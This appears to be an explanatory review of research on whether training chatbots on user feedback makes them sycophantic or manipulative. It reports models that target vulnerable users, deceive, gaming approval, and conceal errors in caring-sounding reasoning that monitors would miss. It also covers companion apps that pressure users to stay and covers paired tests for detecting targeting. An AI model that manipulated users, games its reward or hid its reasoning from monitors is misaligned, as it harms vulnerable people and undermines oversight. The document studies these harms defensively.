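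The scratchpad could change the behaviour it was supposed to explain. The booking model usually invented a successful search when it had no scratchpad. With one, it gave no false information but still left out the error, in one case after writing that mentioning it would not be helpful. Someone monitoring the model by searching its reasoning for open scheming would have missed most of these cases, because the text expressed concern for the user.

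### How much the simulated users can show

Every user in these experiments was simulated by a model following a prompt. The gameable overspender, for example, rated affirming replies higher because the researchers told the rating model that this user wanted affirmation. The study therefore shows how training affects a model when users reward such replies, but it can't show whether, or how often, real people do.

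Williams and colleagues reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to give such feedback, since the model can learn to identify them. It is plausible that such a minority exists. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel. But a person who likes hearing that he was right about a friend might be appalled by a chatbot that recommends heroin. There is much better evidence that some users reward mild validation than that they would reward the most shocking replies in Williams and colleagues' study.

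Targeting gameable users depends on good cues for identifying them, as the test with identical openings showed. The published version of the paper is more careful on this point than the earlier preprint. It states that the incentive to tailor manipulation depends partly on how easily the model can identify such users.

Williams and colleagues also argue that the number of gameable users in a company's data matters, not their share, just as a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training text being about Paris. They are right that 2% of a million conversations is plenty to learn from. But when the cues that identify gameable users are ambiguous, their share still determines whether acting on those cues increases the model's reward, because other users give negative feedback whenever the model mistakes them for gameable ones.

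The researchers also expect better training methods to make the problem worse, because the cause is flawed feedback, not their particular algorithm. That seems right if everything else stays the same, but in a commercial product it doesn't. At Meta, Han and colleagues rewarded helpfulness and safety as well as hearts, and their model mainly learned to be more cheerful and say goodbye too often. The comparison is imperfect because they didn't look for targeted harm and limited the weight given to hearts. Still, it suggests that the extreme behaviour in the simulations is a poor guide to how severe the effect would be in practice.

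The study is also limited by the length of its conversations. The therapy and political conversations had one reply to train on, and the other two settings had two. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with the short ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about slow manipulation, such as making a person gradually more dependent over several weeks. Models might learn such tactics with a better training method, or the tactics might be hard to learn because the reward comes long after the reply that led to it.

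Williams and colleagues explain that using real people would have required them to deploy each new version of a model that was learning to encourage drug use. For this good reason, direct evidence of this kind will probably never come from an open experiment on vulnerable users. They refer instead to a study with human judges.

### Experiments with people and simulated audiences

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then asked people to judge the models' answers to questions about long texts and their solutions to programming problems. After training, the models more often convinced people that their answers were right, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming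 problems.

Unlike in the simulations, real people were fooled in this study. But they were judging factual work in which they had no personal stake, and the models knew nothing about them. Williams and colleagues describe the effect as a narrower form of feedback gaming, in which a model convinces people that it is right when it is wrong. They also argue that the study should underestimate the problem with user feedback, because the models couldn't tailor their tactics to each judge. That argument holds for targeting, but it is less clear for advice about users' own lives, where they may notice bad results that an annotator would never see.

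In *Moloch's Bargain*, a 2025 paper, El and Zou trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, although an increase that large may partly reflect a low starting point. The models behaved this way even when they were instructed to stay truthful. These audiences were language models too, so the results strengthen the case that approval can reward deception in new settings but don't add evidence about real people.

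Hackenburg and colleagues tested nearly 77,000 real people in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also from 2025. Participants discussed political issues with 19 language models, some of which the researchers had trained specifically to persuade. That training made models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is good evidence that later training can increase a model's influence on people. However, the researchers set out to train persuasive models, so the increase was not a side effect of training on user ratings, and persuasion with accurate arguments is not manipulation. The loss of accuracy matters more here because nobody had asked for it.

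### When harmless feedback weakens safety training

All these experiments rewarded approval, success with an audience or persuasion. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (October 2026) found that a model can become less safe without any such reward, while learning from feedback that looks entirely benign. They studied self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself, much as the JD.com shopping assistant did. The copy, called the teacher, receives a request and some extra text, such as a user's comment. The model being trained, called the student, receives only the request and learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

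If $x$ is the request, $f$ the extra text and $y_{<t}$ the reply up to position $t$, one version of the method has the student write the reply and then lowers

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. In the other version, the teacher writes the reply. The improved student becomes the next teacher, and the process repeats.

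The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the original models either refused or answered safely. In one experiment, the extra text came from a simulated user, which the researchers prompted to give general praise and accept refusals, without pressuring the model to comply. One persona, for example, thanked the model for its clear and firm response. Even so, Qwen3 14B, an open model released in 2025, became more willing to help with harmful requests it had not trained on. Its compliance with 440 such requests rose from 31% to as much as 64% when the teacher wrote the replies, and to 55% when the student did.

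Fixed phrases had an even stronger effect. When the extra text was always "Excellent", compliance rose to 97%, and in Microsoft's Phi-4 14B it rose from 26% to 94%. The irrelevant remark "I like Owls" also raised it sharply, but an explicit instruction not to help did not. The models remained as good at mathematics and following instructions, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have seen nothing wrong. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the effect was more severe in larger ones.

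These figures describe something near the worst case, because the researchers reported each model at the point in training where its scores on two such tests were jointly highest. The training requests were also harmful, and in preliminary work randomly generated harmless requests did not have this effect. The researchers could produce it with harmless requests only by using an algorithm to select those most likely to weaken safety. However, mixing ordinary requests in with the harmful ones did not prevent the effect.

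The study measured compliance with dangerous requests, not manipulation. No user's approval depended on the harmful answers, so the result isn't an example of feedback gaming, and a filter that looked for users who rewarded bad replies would have found none. The study is only indirectly relevant to manipulation. If learning from users' comments first weakens a model's safety training, the model would produce more harmful replies that later training on users' ratings could reinforce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test the two kinds of training together.

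## Has training on user data made deployed chatbots manipulative?

The public evidence does not show that training on user data has made a deployed chatbot manipulative, though such training probably helped make one sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and encouraged rash decisions. Studies have also found replies from Claude, ChatGPT and companion apps that may harm people and still win their approval or hold their attention. A badly chosen reward would reinforce such replies, but none of these studies traced the replies to training on user data.

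### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company builds an update. After pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, it runs reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Staff test many small changes separately, then combine them into one model.

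The April update included changes to memory and the freshness of the data, among others. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

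OpenAI called its account an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". In a shorter report from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted more bluntly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so the April update may have given ratings more influence over training rather than introducing them.

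An invented example shows why it is hard to say which change was responsible. Suppose the old reward scored a flattering reply 0.30 lower than a plain one, and each of three changes raised its relative score by 0.12. Flattery would still score 0.18 lower with any one change and 0.06 lower with any two, but with all three it would score 0.06 higher, and training would start to favour it. Each change would look harmless when tested alone, and leaving out any one of them would have prevented the problem. It would then be equally true to say that the ratings or the fresher data caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's reports don't include the real weights or scores.

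The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the restoration took about 24 hours.

Before release, OpenAI's offline tests of the model, which run it on prepared questions, generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although several were more worried about its tone and style. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model,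 which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test had little chance of revealing the problem. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, by which of two replies users prefer, and by how much they use the product. The company had also added thumbs ratings to the reward, and a model that learns to win approval by flattering people will do well in a test that measures approval.

It is less clear whether the update made ChatGPT manipulative. According to OpenAI, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. A reply that exploited a user's distress to get a good rating would count as manipulation under the definition used here, but OpenAI published no transcripts and didn't report whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. The speed of the discovery suggests the behaviour was widespread. If the model had flattered only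 the 2% of users who rewarded it, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, two days of monitoring might well have missed it.

The best alternative explanation is that the model learned nothing new from the ratings. Yang and colleagues found that open models were already sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning. If GPT-4o was too, the primary reward signal may have been suppressing its sycophancy, and anything that weakened that signal would have let it return. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so it can't show which explanation is right. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general.

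Still, the ratings probably contributed. OpenAI could examine its own training runs and had little to gain from blaming its own reward, and the mechanism it describes is the one the experiments would lead us to expect. But neither report includes a comparison with a model trained in the same way without the ratings.

### How users rated potentially harmful conversations with Claude

OpenAI did not publish the ratings that people gave to the sycophantic replies, but researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto have published similar data for Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because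 they could rarely tell from a transcript what the person did afterwards.

| What the conversation could distort | A moderate case | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude validates a questionable belief | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user says they trust only Claude's ethical guidance |
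| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its grades were within one step of a human's. This is a loose measure of agreement, because a grader could call every severe case moderate and still be within one step. The resulting rates are therefore rough estimates.

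Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe distortion of beliefs, appeared in about 1,100 conversations, or 0.076% of the sample. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than 0.01% of conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The rate was also higher among users who seemed vulnerable. Anthropic says Claude's influence on people who seek personal advice is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

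Some of the conversations closely resemble the lonely man's. Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", told users they deserved better and advised them to leave. People nearly always asked for these verdicts and seldom disputed them. When a conversation threatened to distort someone's beliefs, it was usually because Claude had validated what the person already thought, and rarely because it had invented facts. This doesn't establish manipulation, because the grades measure what might happen to the user, not whether the reply served some other purpose.

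To find out whether people liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across subjects.

The ratings differed more when the transcript contained signs of actual harm. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. Those who had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgment against their own values gave ratings far below average, and many expressed regret. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then written things like "it wasn't me". A reward based on these ratings would therefore encourage harms that users don't notice, such as false beliefs, while discouraging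 the ones they recognize.

This is the best evidence from real use that people approve of replies that may harm them, but it has two important gaps. The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they don't show which reply earned the thumbs-up. They also don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Someone grateful to be heard might have given that a thumbs-up too.

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model, a reward model that predicts people's preferences, would pass on users' tastes. The one they tested had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They selected 360 artificial requests likely to draw out disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to pick the reply it scored highest from batches of increasing size. If the model favoured or penalised disempowering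 replies, their share of the picks would rise or fall as the batches grew, but it changed little.

This is mildly reassuring, since the preference model didn't show the tendency found in users' raw ratings. But a neutral reward won't remove a model's existing tendency. An average close to zero can also hide large effects in both directions. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models scored agreement with false beliefs higher on some prompts and correction higher on others. Sharma and colleagues report that their preference model, too, sometimes chose the disempowering reply over an available alternative. Their grader was also noisy, sometimes classifying the same advice differently if the reply added a phrase such as "but you know best".

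The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. A new model that had learned from users' approval could produce such a rise, but the increase took several months, and a change in the model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Signs of vulnerability among users also rose over the same period. The researchers suggest that people may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or that more vulnerable people had started to leave ratings.

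The simplest explanation for the conversations is that people asked for verdicts, scripts and reassurance, and a model trained in the ordinary way to be helpful provided them. Sharma and colleagues warn that training on these ratings would be dangerous, but they don't say it caused what they found.

### Long conversations and delusional spirals

If a company rewarded its chatbot for attention instead of ratings, training would reinforce whatever keeps people talking. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, give some idea of what that might be. They collected the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose relatives had reported it. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. All 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking. Some believed they had discovered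 new physics, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. One died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

The researchers defined 28 features that a message could have, such as a declaration of romantic interest or a chatbot's claim to be sentient. They used one of Google's Gemini models to label the messages. People who checked a sample of the flagged messages agreed with about two-thirds of the labels. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, and 21% implied that the chatbot had feelings or consciousness.

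They then tested which features went with longer conversations. For each message, they predicted the number of messages still to come, $n$, roughly as

$$\log n = \alpha + \beta c + \gamma p,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the message has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $p$ is the message's relative position in the conversation. The remainder is $e^{\beta}$ times as long after a message with the feature as after one without it. After romantic messages, from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued for more than twice as long. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, they continued for more than 50% longer. (The paper's wording is "more than 50% as long", but the estimated effect is positive, so this must mean longer.)

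It is tempting to read this as evidence that declarations of love keep people talking, but the calculation can't establish that. If a conversation has $T$ messages in total and a fraction $p$ of it is over, the number remaining is

$$n = T(1-p).$$

At a given relative position in a conversation, the number of messages left depends only on the total length. At the halfway point, a 100-message conversation has 50 left, and a 200-message conversation has 100 left. The regression therefore mainly shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Romantic messages might have made those conversations longer, or people might become romantic only after talking for hours. Moore and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

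The user's feelings could also explain both the chatbot's romantic messages and the length of the conversations. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. A person who has fallen in love with a chatbot will probably write to it a lot, regardless of how it replies.

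Even so, the correlation matters for training, because a careless developer could build it into a reward. If a company trained a reward model on logs like these to predict how long a conversation would continue, the model would give high scores to declarations of love whether or not they prolong conversations, since it would learn only that they are correlated with longer ones. Meta's models learned to say "bye" too often in the same way. If the company instead rewarded the chatbot for the length of its own live conversations, declarations of love would increase its reward only if they kept people talking.

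The study contains no evidence that OpenAI used either kind of reward. Moore and colleagues note that chatbot companies often deny optimising for time spent, and chat logs can't confirm or refute this. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Moore says that chatbots "are trained to be overly enthusiastic". That fits OpenAI's account of the April update, but it is his interpretation, and the study didn't test it. The logs also can't isolate that update's effects, since several participants' records cover more than two years.

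Role-play explains this behavior at least as well as training on user data does. Several participants had been writing stories or screenplays with the chatbot before they came to believe in it. Another asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another. A language model continues the text it is given, so if that text is a romance with a conscious machine, the next line will probably fit the story. The model could have learned to do this from novels in its pre-training data, without being rewarded for keeping users in the conversation.

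Everyone in the study's sample had reported harm, there was no comparison group, and one person supplied 31% of the messages. The findings therefore describe what such conversations contain, but not how common they are or how the same model behaves with people who don't become deluded.

According to Moore and colleagues, seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 include allegations of dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. These allegations concern what happened to users, so a court could accept all of them and still not know whether ratings, fine-tuning data or role-play produced the chatbot's replies. The same is true of the suit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. A complaint would be evidence about training only if it drew on records of what the company had rewarded and how the model changed as a result.

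### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The clearest examples of manipulation in deployed products come from companion apps, which sell friendship or romance with a chatbot. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. In each conversation, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's chatbot and then said it was leaving. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and checked them for emotional manipulation.

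The study found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. In others, the chatbot demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss or described holding the user back by force.

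These replies fit the definition of manipulation better than anything OpenAI reported about GPT-4o. They pressure someone who has just said they want to leave, with the aim of keeping them in the app. Heavy users probably get them most often. In real conversations with Flourish and an older chatbot, Cleverbot, 11% to 23% of people said goodbye before leaving, but more than half did in the longest conversations.

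De Freitas and colleagues then tested the same tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines the results of both experiments.

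| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| A plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

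All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did, for reasons other than enjoyment. The hint made people curious, and the more forceful replies made some angry enough to argue. Three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed out of politeness, and some reassured the chatbot. A third experiment found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect didn't depend on a long relationship.

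A company that rewarded its model for messages sent after a goodbye would therefore reinforce all of these tactics, and an angry message would count as much as a friendly one. Also penalizing the model when users quit would discourage grabbing and pleading. It would probably not discourage the hint, which kept people longest and didn't make them want to quit any more than the neutral farewell did. This is an inference from the experiments, in which the researchers reused manipulative farewells from the real apps and didn't train a model.

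The audit of the six apps also can't show how the replies arose. A chatbot may plead with people to stay because training rewarded it, because its instructions describe a needy character or because the company wrote a rule for goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that the purpose of the app matters. The five apps that used manipulation earn more when people stay longer, while Flourish is a public benefit corporation concerned with mental health. But one exception is weak evidence, especially as Flourish may also differ in its underlying model and instructions. Sources of income don't explain the differences among the other five, since Chai and Talkie both carried advertisements and sold premium features, yet Talkie's chatbots were manipulative four times as often as Chai's.

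Much of the behaviour may come from the characters the chatbots play. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and Character.AI advertises millions of user-created characters. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will object when users leave. A model trained on enough romantic fiction can play him convincingly without any training on ratings or session length, and a reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm reads like role-play. This explanation works less well for Replika, which offers a single companion and still used manipulation in 31% of its replies.

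User data could also have made these apps more manipulative without any training. If characters who beg people to stay hold users' attention longer, they may become more popular, and the app will then show them to more new users. If the company later trained on its chat logs, as Character.AI appears to have done, the most popular characters would also supply the most examples for the next model to imitate.

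## How can manipulation be detected in a model's behaviour?

The most direct way to detect targeted manipulation is to give a model the same request from two users who differ only in signs of vulnerability, then compare the replies. If the model advises lonely users to drop a friend more often than it advises other users to, their loneliness is probably the reason. Experiments with people can measure whether such replies change anyone's mind, and transcripts of real conversations can show whether the replies occur outside a test. These methods detect behaviour, but showing that training on user data caused it requires further evidence.

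### Why averages hide targeted manipulation

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable and everyone has equally many conversations. The model harms vulnerable users in half of their conversations and never harms anyone else, so 1% of all conversations are harmful. If a share $h$ of conversations is harmful, the probability that a random sample of $n$ contains none of them is

$$(1-h)^n.$$

With $h = 0.01$, an auditor who read 100 random conversations ($n = 100$) would have about a 37% chance of missing the problem, and would need to read about 300 to reduce this to 5%. If the auditor instead read ten conversations with vulnerable users, $h$ would be 0.5 and the chance of missing the problem would be about 0.1%.

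Grading mistakes make random samples even less useful. Suppose a grader catches every harmful conversation but also flags 2% of harmless ones. In 10,000 random conversations, it flags 100 harmful and 198 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the flags are false. In 100 conversations with vulnerable users, it flags 50 harmful ones and one harmless one.

The average rate of harmful replies can fall while targeted harm grows. Suppose an old version of the model gave harmful replies in 2% of conversations, for ordinary and vulnerable users alike, and a new version gives them in 0.5% of ordinary users' conversations and 50% of vulnerable users'. If vulnerable users account for 2% of conversations, the overall rate falls to about 1.5%, and a company that tracked only this number would believe it had made the model safer.

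### How to run a paired-user test

Each pair starts from a request where a harmful reply is plausible and might win approval. For the lonely man, both versions would describe the same two cancellations and ask whether to stop seeing the friend. One would add "I have nobody else to talk to" and the other "I have plenty of other people to talk to". Everything else stays the same, including length and spelling, because a model might react to those too. A third version without either sentence helps show which one changed the reply.

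Real users seldom describe their situation so plainly, so testers should vary the signs of vulnerability. One user might mention eating alone again, another might write at four in the morning, and a third might say that the tablet on the ward has no other app. In some pairs, testers can put the sign in the chatbot's stored notes instead of the message. They can also vary the number of signs. If harmful replies become steadily more common as the number of signs rises from one to three, that is stronger evidence of targeting than a single comparison could provide.

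The test can reveal only the cues that the tester varies. One model in Williams and colleagues' study learned to harm users who liked red, and a tester who varied only loneliness would have missed this.

Some manipulation takes several turns, as when a chatbot learns about a person's weakness in one message and uses it three messages later. Testers can write all of the user's messages in advance, which keeps the pair matched but makes the user sound odd if the chatbot asks a question the script doesn't answer. Alternatively, another language model can play both users and respond naturally, but the two conversations then diverge, and a difference at the end may come from something the simulated user happened to say. It is sensible to use both methods and check whether the results agree.

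Graders shouldn't know whether a reply was written to a lonely user, because graders who expect lonely users to be manipulated are more likely to find manipulation. This is hard to hide, since the reply often mentions the loneliness. One solution is to grade in two steps. Graders first see the reply with any mention of the user's situation removed and answer concrete questions, such as whether it discourages contact with other people. They then read the whole exchange and judge whether the reply exploits the user's situation.

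If a language model grades the conversations, people need to check a sample of its grades. The sample should include conversations the grader passed as well as ones it flagged, because checking only the flagged ones can't reveal manipulation that the grader missed.

### An invented result

Suppose testers run 200 pairs and get these grades.

| | Control reply harmful | Control reply harmless |
|---|---|---|
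| **Vulnerable reply harmful** | 10 | 24 |
| **Vulnerable reply harmless** | 6 | 160 |

The model harmed the vulnerable user in 34 pairs (17%) and the control user in 16 (8%). To check whether chance could explain the difference, McNemar's exact test looks only at the 30 pairs in which the two grades differ. If the signs of vulnerability had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 is

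$$p = \frac{2}{2^{30}}\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{30}{k} \approx 0.001.$$

This is strong evidence that the signs of vulnerability made harmful replies more common on these requests. The estimated increase is 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 14).

The result doesn't identify which of the 24 replies were targeted. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and chance produced six pairs in the other direction, so about six of the 24 may well be due to chance too. Asking each question 20 times would give a rate for each pair. The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the testers wrote ten requests and reworded each one 20 times, they have much less evidence than 200 independent pairs would provide.

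A harmful reply also isn't necessarily manipulative. The model might agree more readily with anyone who sounds sad, without using their sadness to achieve anything. Graders have to look at how each reply works and what purpose it serves. The 17% is not an estimate of the rate among real users, because the testers chose requests that invite harmful replies.

A test that finds no difference is harder to interpret. A model that manipulated everybody would produce no gap, so testers should always report both rates. The test can also miss a small gap. If the grades had differed in only eight pairs, six of them harmful in the vulnerable version, the increase would be 2 percentage points and $p$ would be 0.29. An increase of that size would still mean 20,000 more harmful replies in a million conversations with vulnerable users.

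### A paired test of 15 customer-service chatbots

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 15 models, using chatbots that a business has secretly told to promote an option. In one scenario, an airline customer must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund and says money is extremely tight. Without instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When the researchers told it to promote the voucher, it strongly suggested it and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

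They used 540 scenarios and always made the model promote the option it had not recommended by itself. Each customer disclosed one of four difficulties or stated its opposite. Two language models then graded whether a reply used the disclosure as a reason or as pressure to take the promoted option. Jiang and colleagues measured targeting as

$$\tau = (e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}} - e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}}) - (e_{\text{goal, control}} - e_{\text{no goal, control}}),$$

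where $e$ is the share of replies that exploited the disclosure. If a sales goal raised that share from 2% to 20% for vulnerable customers and from 2% to 10% for the controls, $\tau$ would be 10 percentage points. The subtraction removes any increase that the goal causes for everyone.

These are the results for the nine open models when the instruction didn't require them to hide the goal.

| Vulnerable version | Control version | Targeting, in percentage points |
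|---|---|---|
| Too anxious to think straight | Calm | +6.7 |
| Very short of money | Money is not an issue | +10.4 |
| Doesn't understand such things | Knows how they work | −3.4 |
| Has nobody to discuss it with | Has family and friends | No effect |

The negative figure illustrates why a neutral third version is useful. A chatbot can also turn a customer's confidence into a sales argument, for example by flattering them, so it may exploit control users too. In the last row, which is the most relevant to the lonely man, isolation alone didn't make exploitation more common. But when these chatbots did exploit isolation, they most often offered to be the one the customer could rely on.

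Models differed widely in how much they targeted vulnerable customers, so giving a chatbot a sales goal does not inevitably lead to targeting. The newest Gemini model exploited customers who were distressed or worried about money about 20 points more often than it exploited matched controls. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the hidden goal. GPT-5.4-mini often did, but it exploited customers who were short of money less than it exploited the controls, and it told one of them not to buy the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

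To check the language models' grades, two people graded 300 replies without knowing the model or the instruction. Their agreement on whether a reply exploited the customer was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language models' grades matched the human ones with a kappa of 0.89, but this was measured only on the 252 replies on which both people had agreed. Across all replies, the two language models agreed with each other much less about exploitation than about whether the reply promoted the option at all. Some replies are hard for both people and models to judge, and leaving them out makes the models seem more reliable as graders.

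In this study, an instruction caused the manipulation, and each conversation had only one reply. The study shows that paired tests can detect targeting, but it provides no evidence about what models learn from user data.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

A paired-user test measures how often a model tries to manipulate people, which researchers call its propensity. Measuring whether the attempts work, which they call efficacy, requires human participants. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both for Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India.

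Participants formed an opinion about a public policy, or about which of two investment funds or two food supplements to choose. Some then discussed it for at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics with one group, and not to deceive anyone or invent information with another. A third group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to the model. Afterwards participants stated their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by giving up part of their payment for a donation or a supplement trial. At the end, the researchers told participants that the non-profits, funds and supplements were fictitious.

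A language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. Both versions changed people's views on policy more than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. In the other two domains, the instruction to manipulate helped on some measures but not on others.

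People were less likely to change their minds in conversations containing appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the model disparaged others or made them doubt their surroundings. The researchers didn't correct these correlations for multiple comparisons. Appeals to guilt may put people off, or the model may have resorted to them when people were already resisting.

Results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, and results from India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. Testing a chatbot only on British voters would therefore reveal little about its effect on Indian patients.

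In these experiments the model always had a hidden goal, so the 8.8% figure doesn't measure how often it manipulates people spontaneously. Measuring that would require another group who talked to the model without any such instruction. The comparison with cards also doesn't separate manipulation from honest persuasion, because some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. King (2026) cautions in DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Akbulut and colleagues leave the manipulation of vulnerable groups to future research.

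Shen and colleagues included conversations without a hidden aim in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Beliefs changed by an average of 5.8 points on the 100-point scale with a hidden aim, whether harmful or prosocial, and by 1.4 points without one. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so it took hundreds of participants to see the difference. A company couldn't detect an effect of this size by interviewing a few dozen users.

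Giving the chatbot a profile of the participant's personality, values and circumstances made no significant difference. This is mild evidence against the fear that a personal profile is all a model needs to manipulate someone. However, the participants were a general sample, had a single conversation of five to ten turns, and discussed nothing extreme, so the result doesn't show whether a chatbot could have more influence over a dependent user after months of conversation.

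Shen and colleagues also tried several existing methods of detecting manipulation on these conversations, and none correlated well with how much people's beliefs had changed. Language models that read a conversation and predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5, but even the best, GPT-4o, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. So a transcript can show that a chatbot pressured someone, but it doesn't reliably show whether the pressure changed their beliefs.

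### Searching transcripts with classifiers

Companies hold far too many conversations for people to read, so they need classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Jiang and colleagues tested how well classifiers recognise promotional replies that exploit something a customer has disclosed. Half the promotional replies in each set did this, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Language models that were simply asked whether a reply did this were right at most 62% of the time. Smaller models trained on labelled examples were right 79% of the time when they saw only the reply and 83% when they also saw the customer's message.

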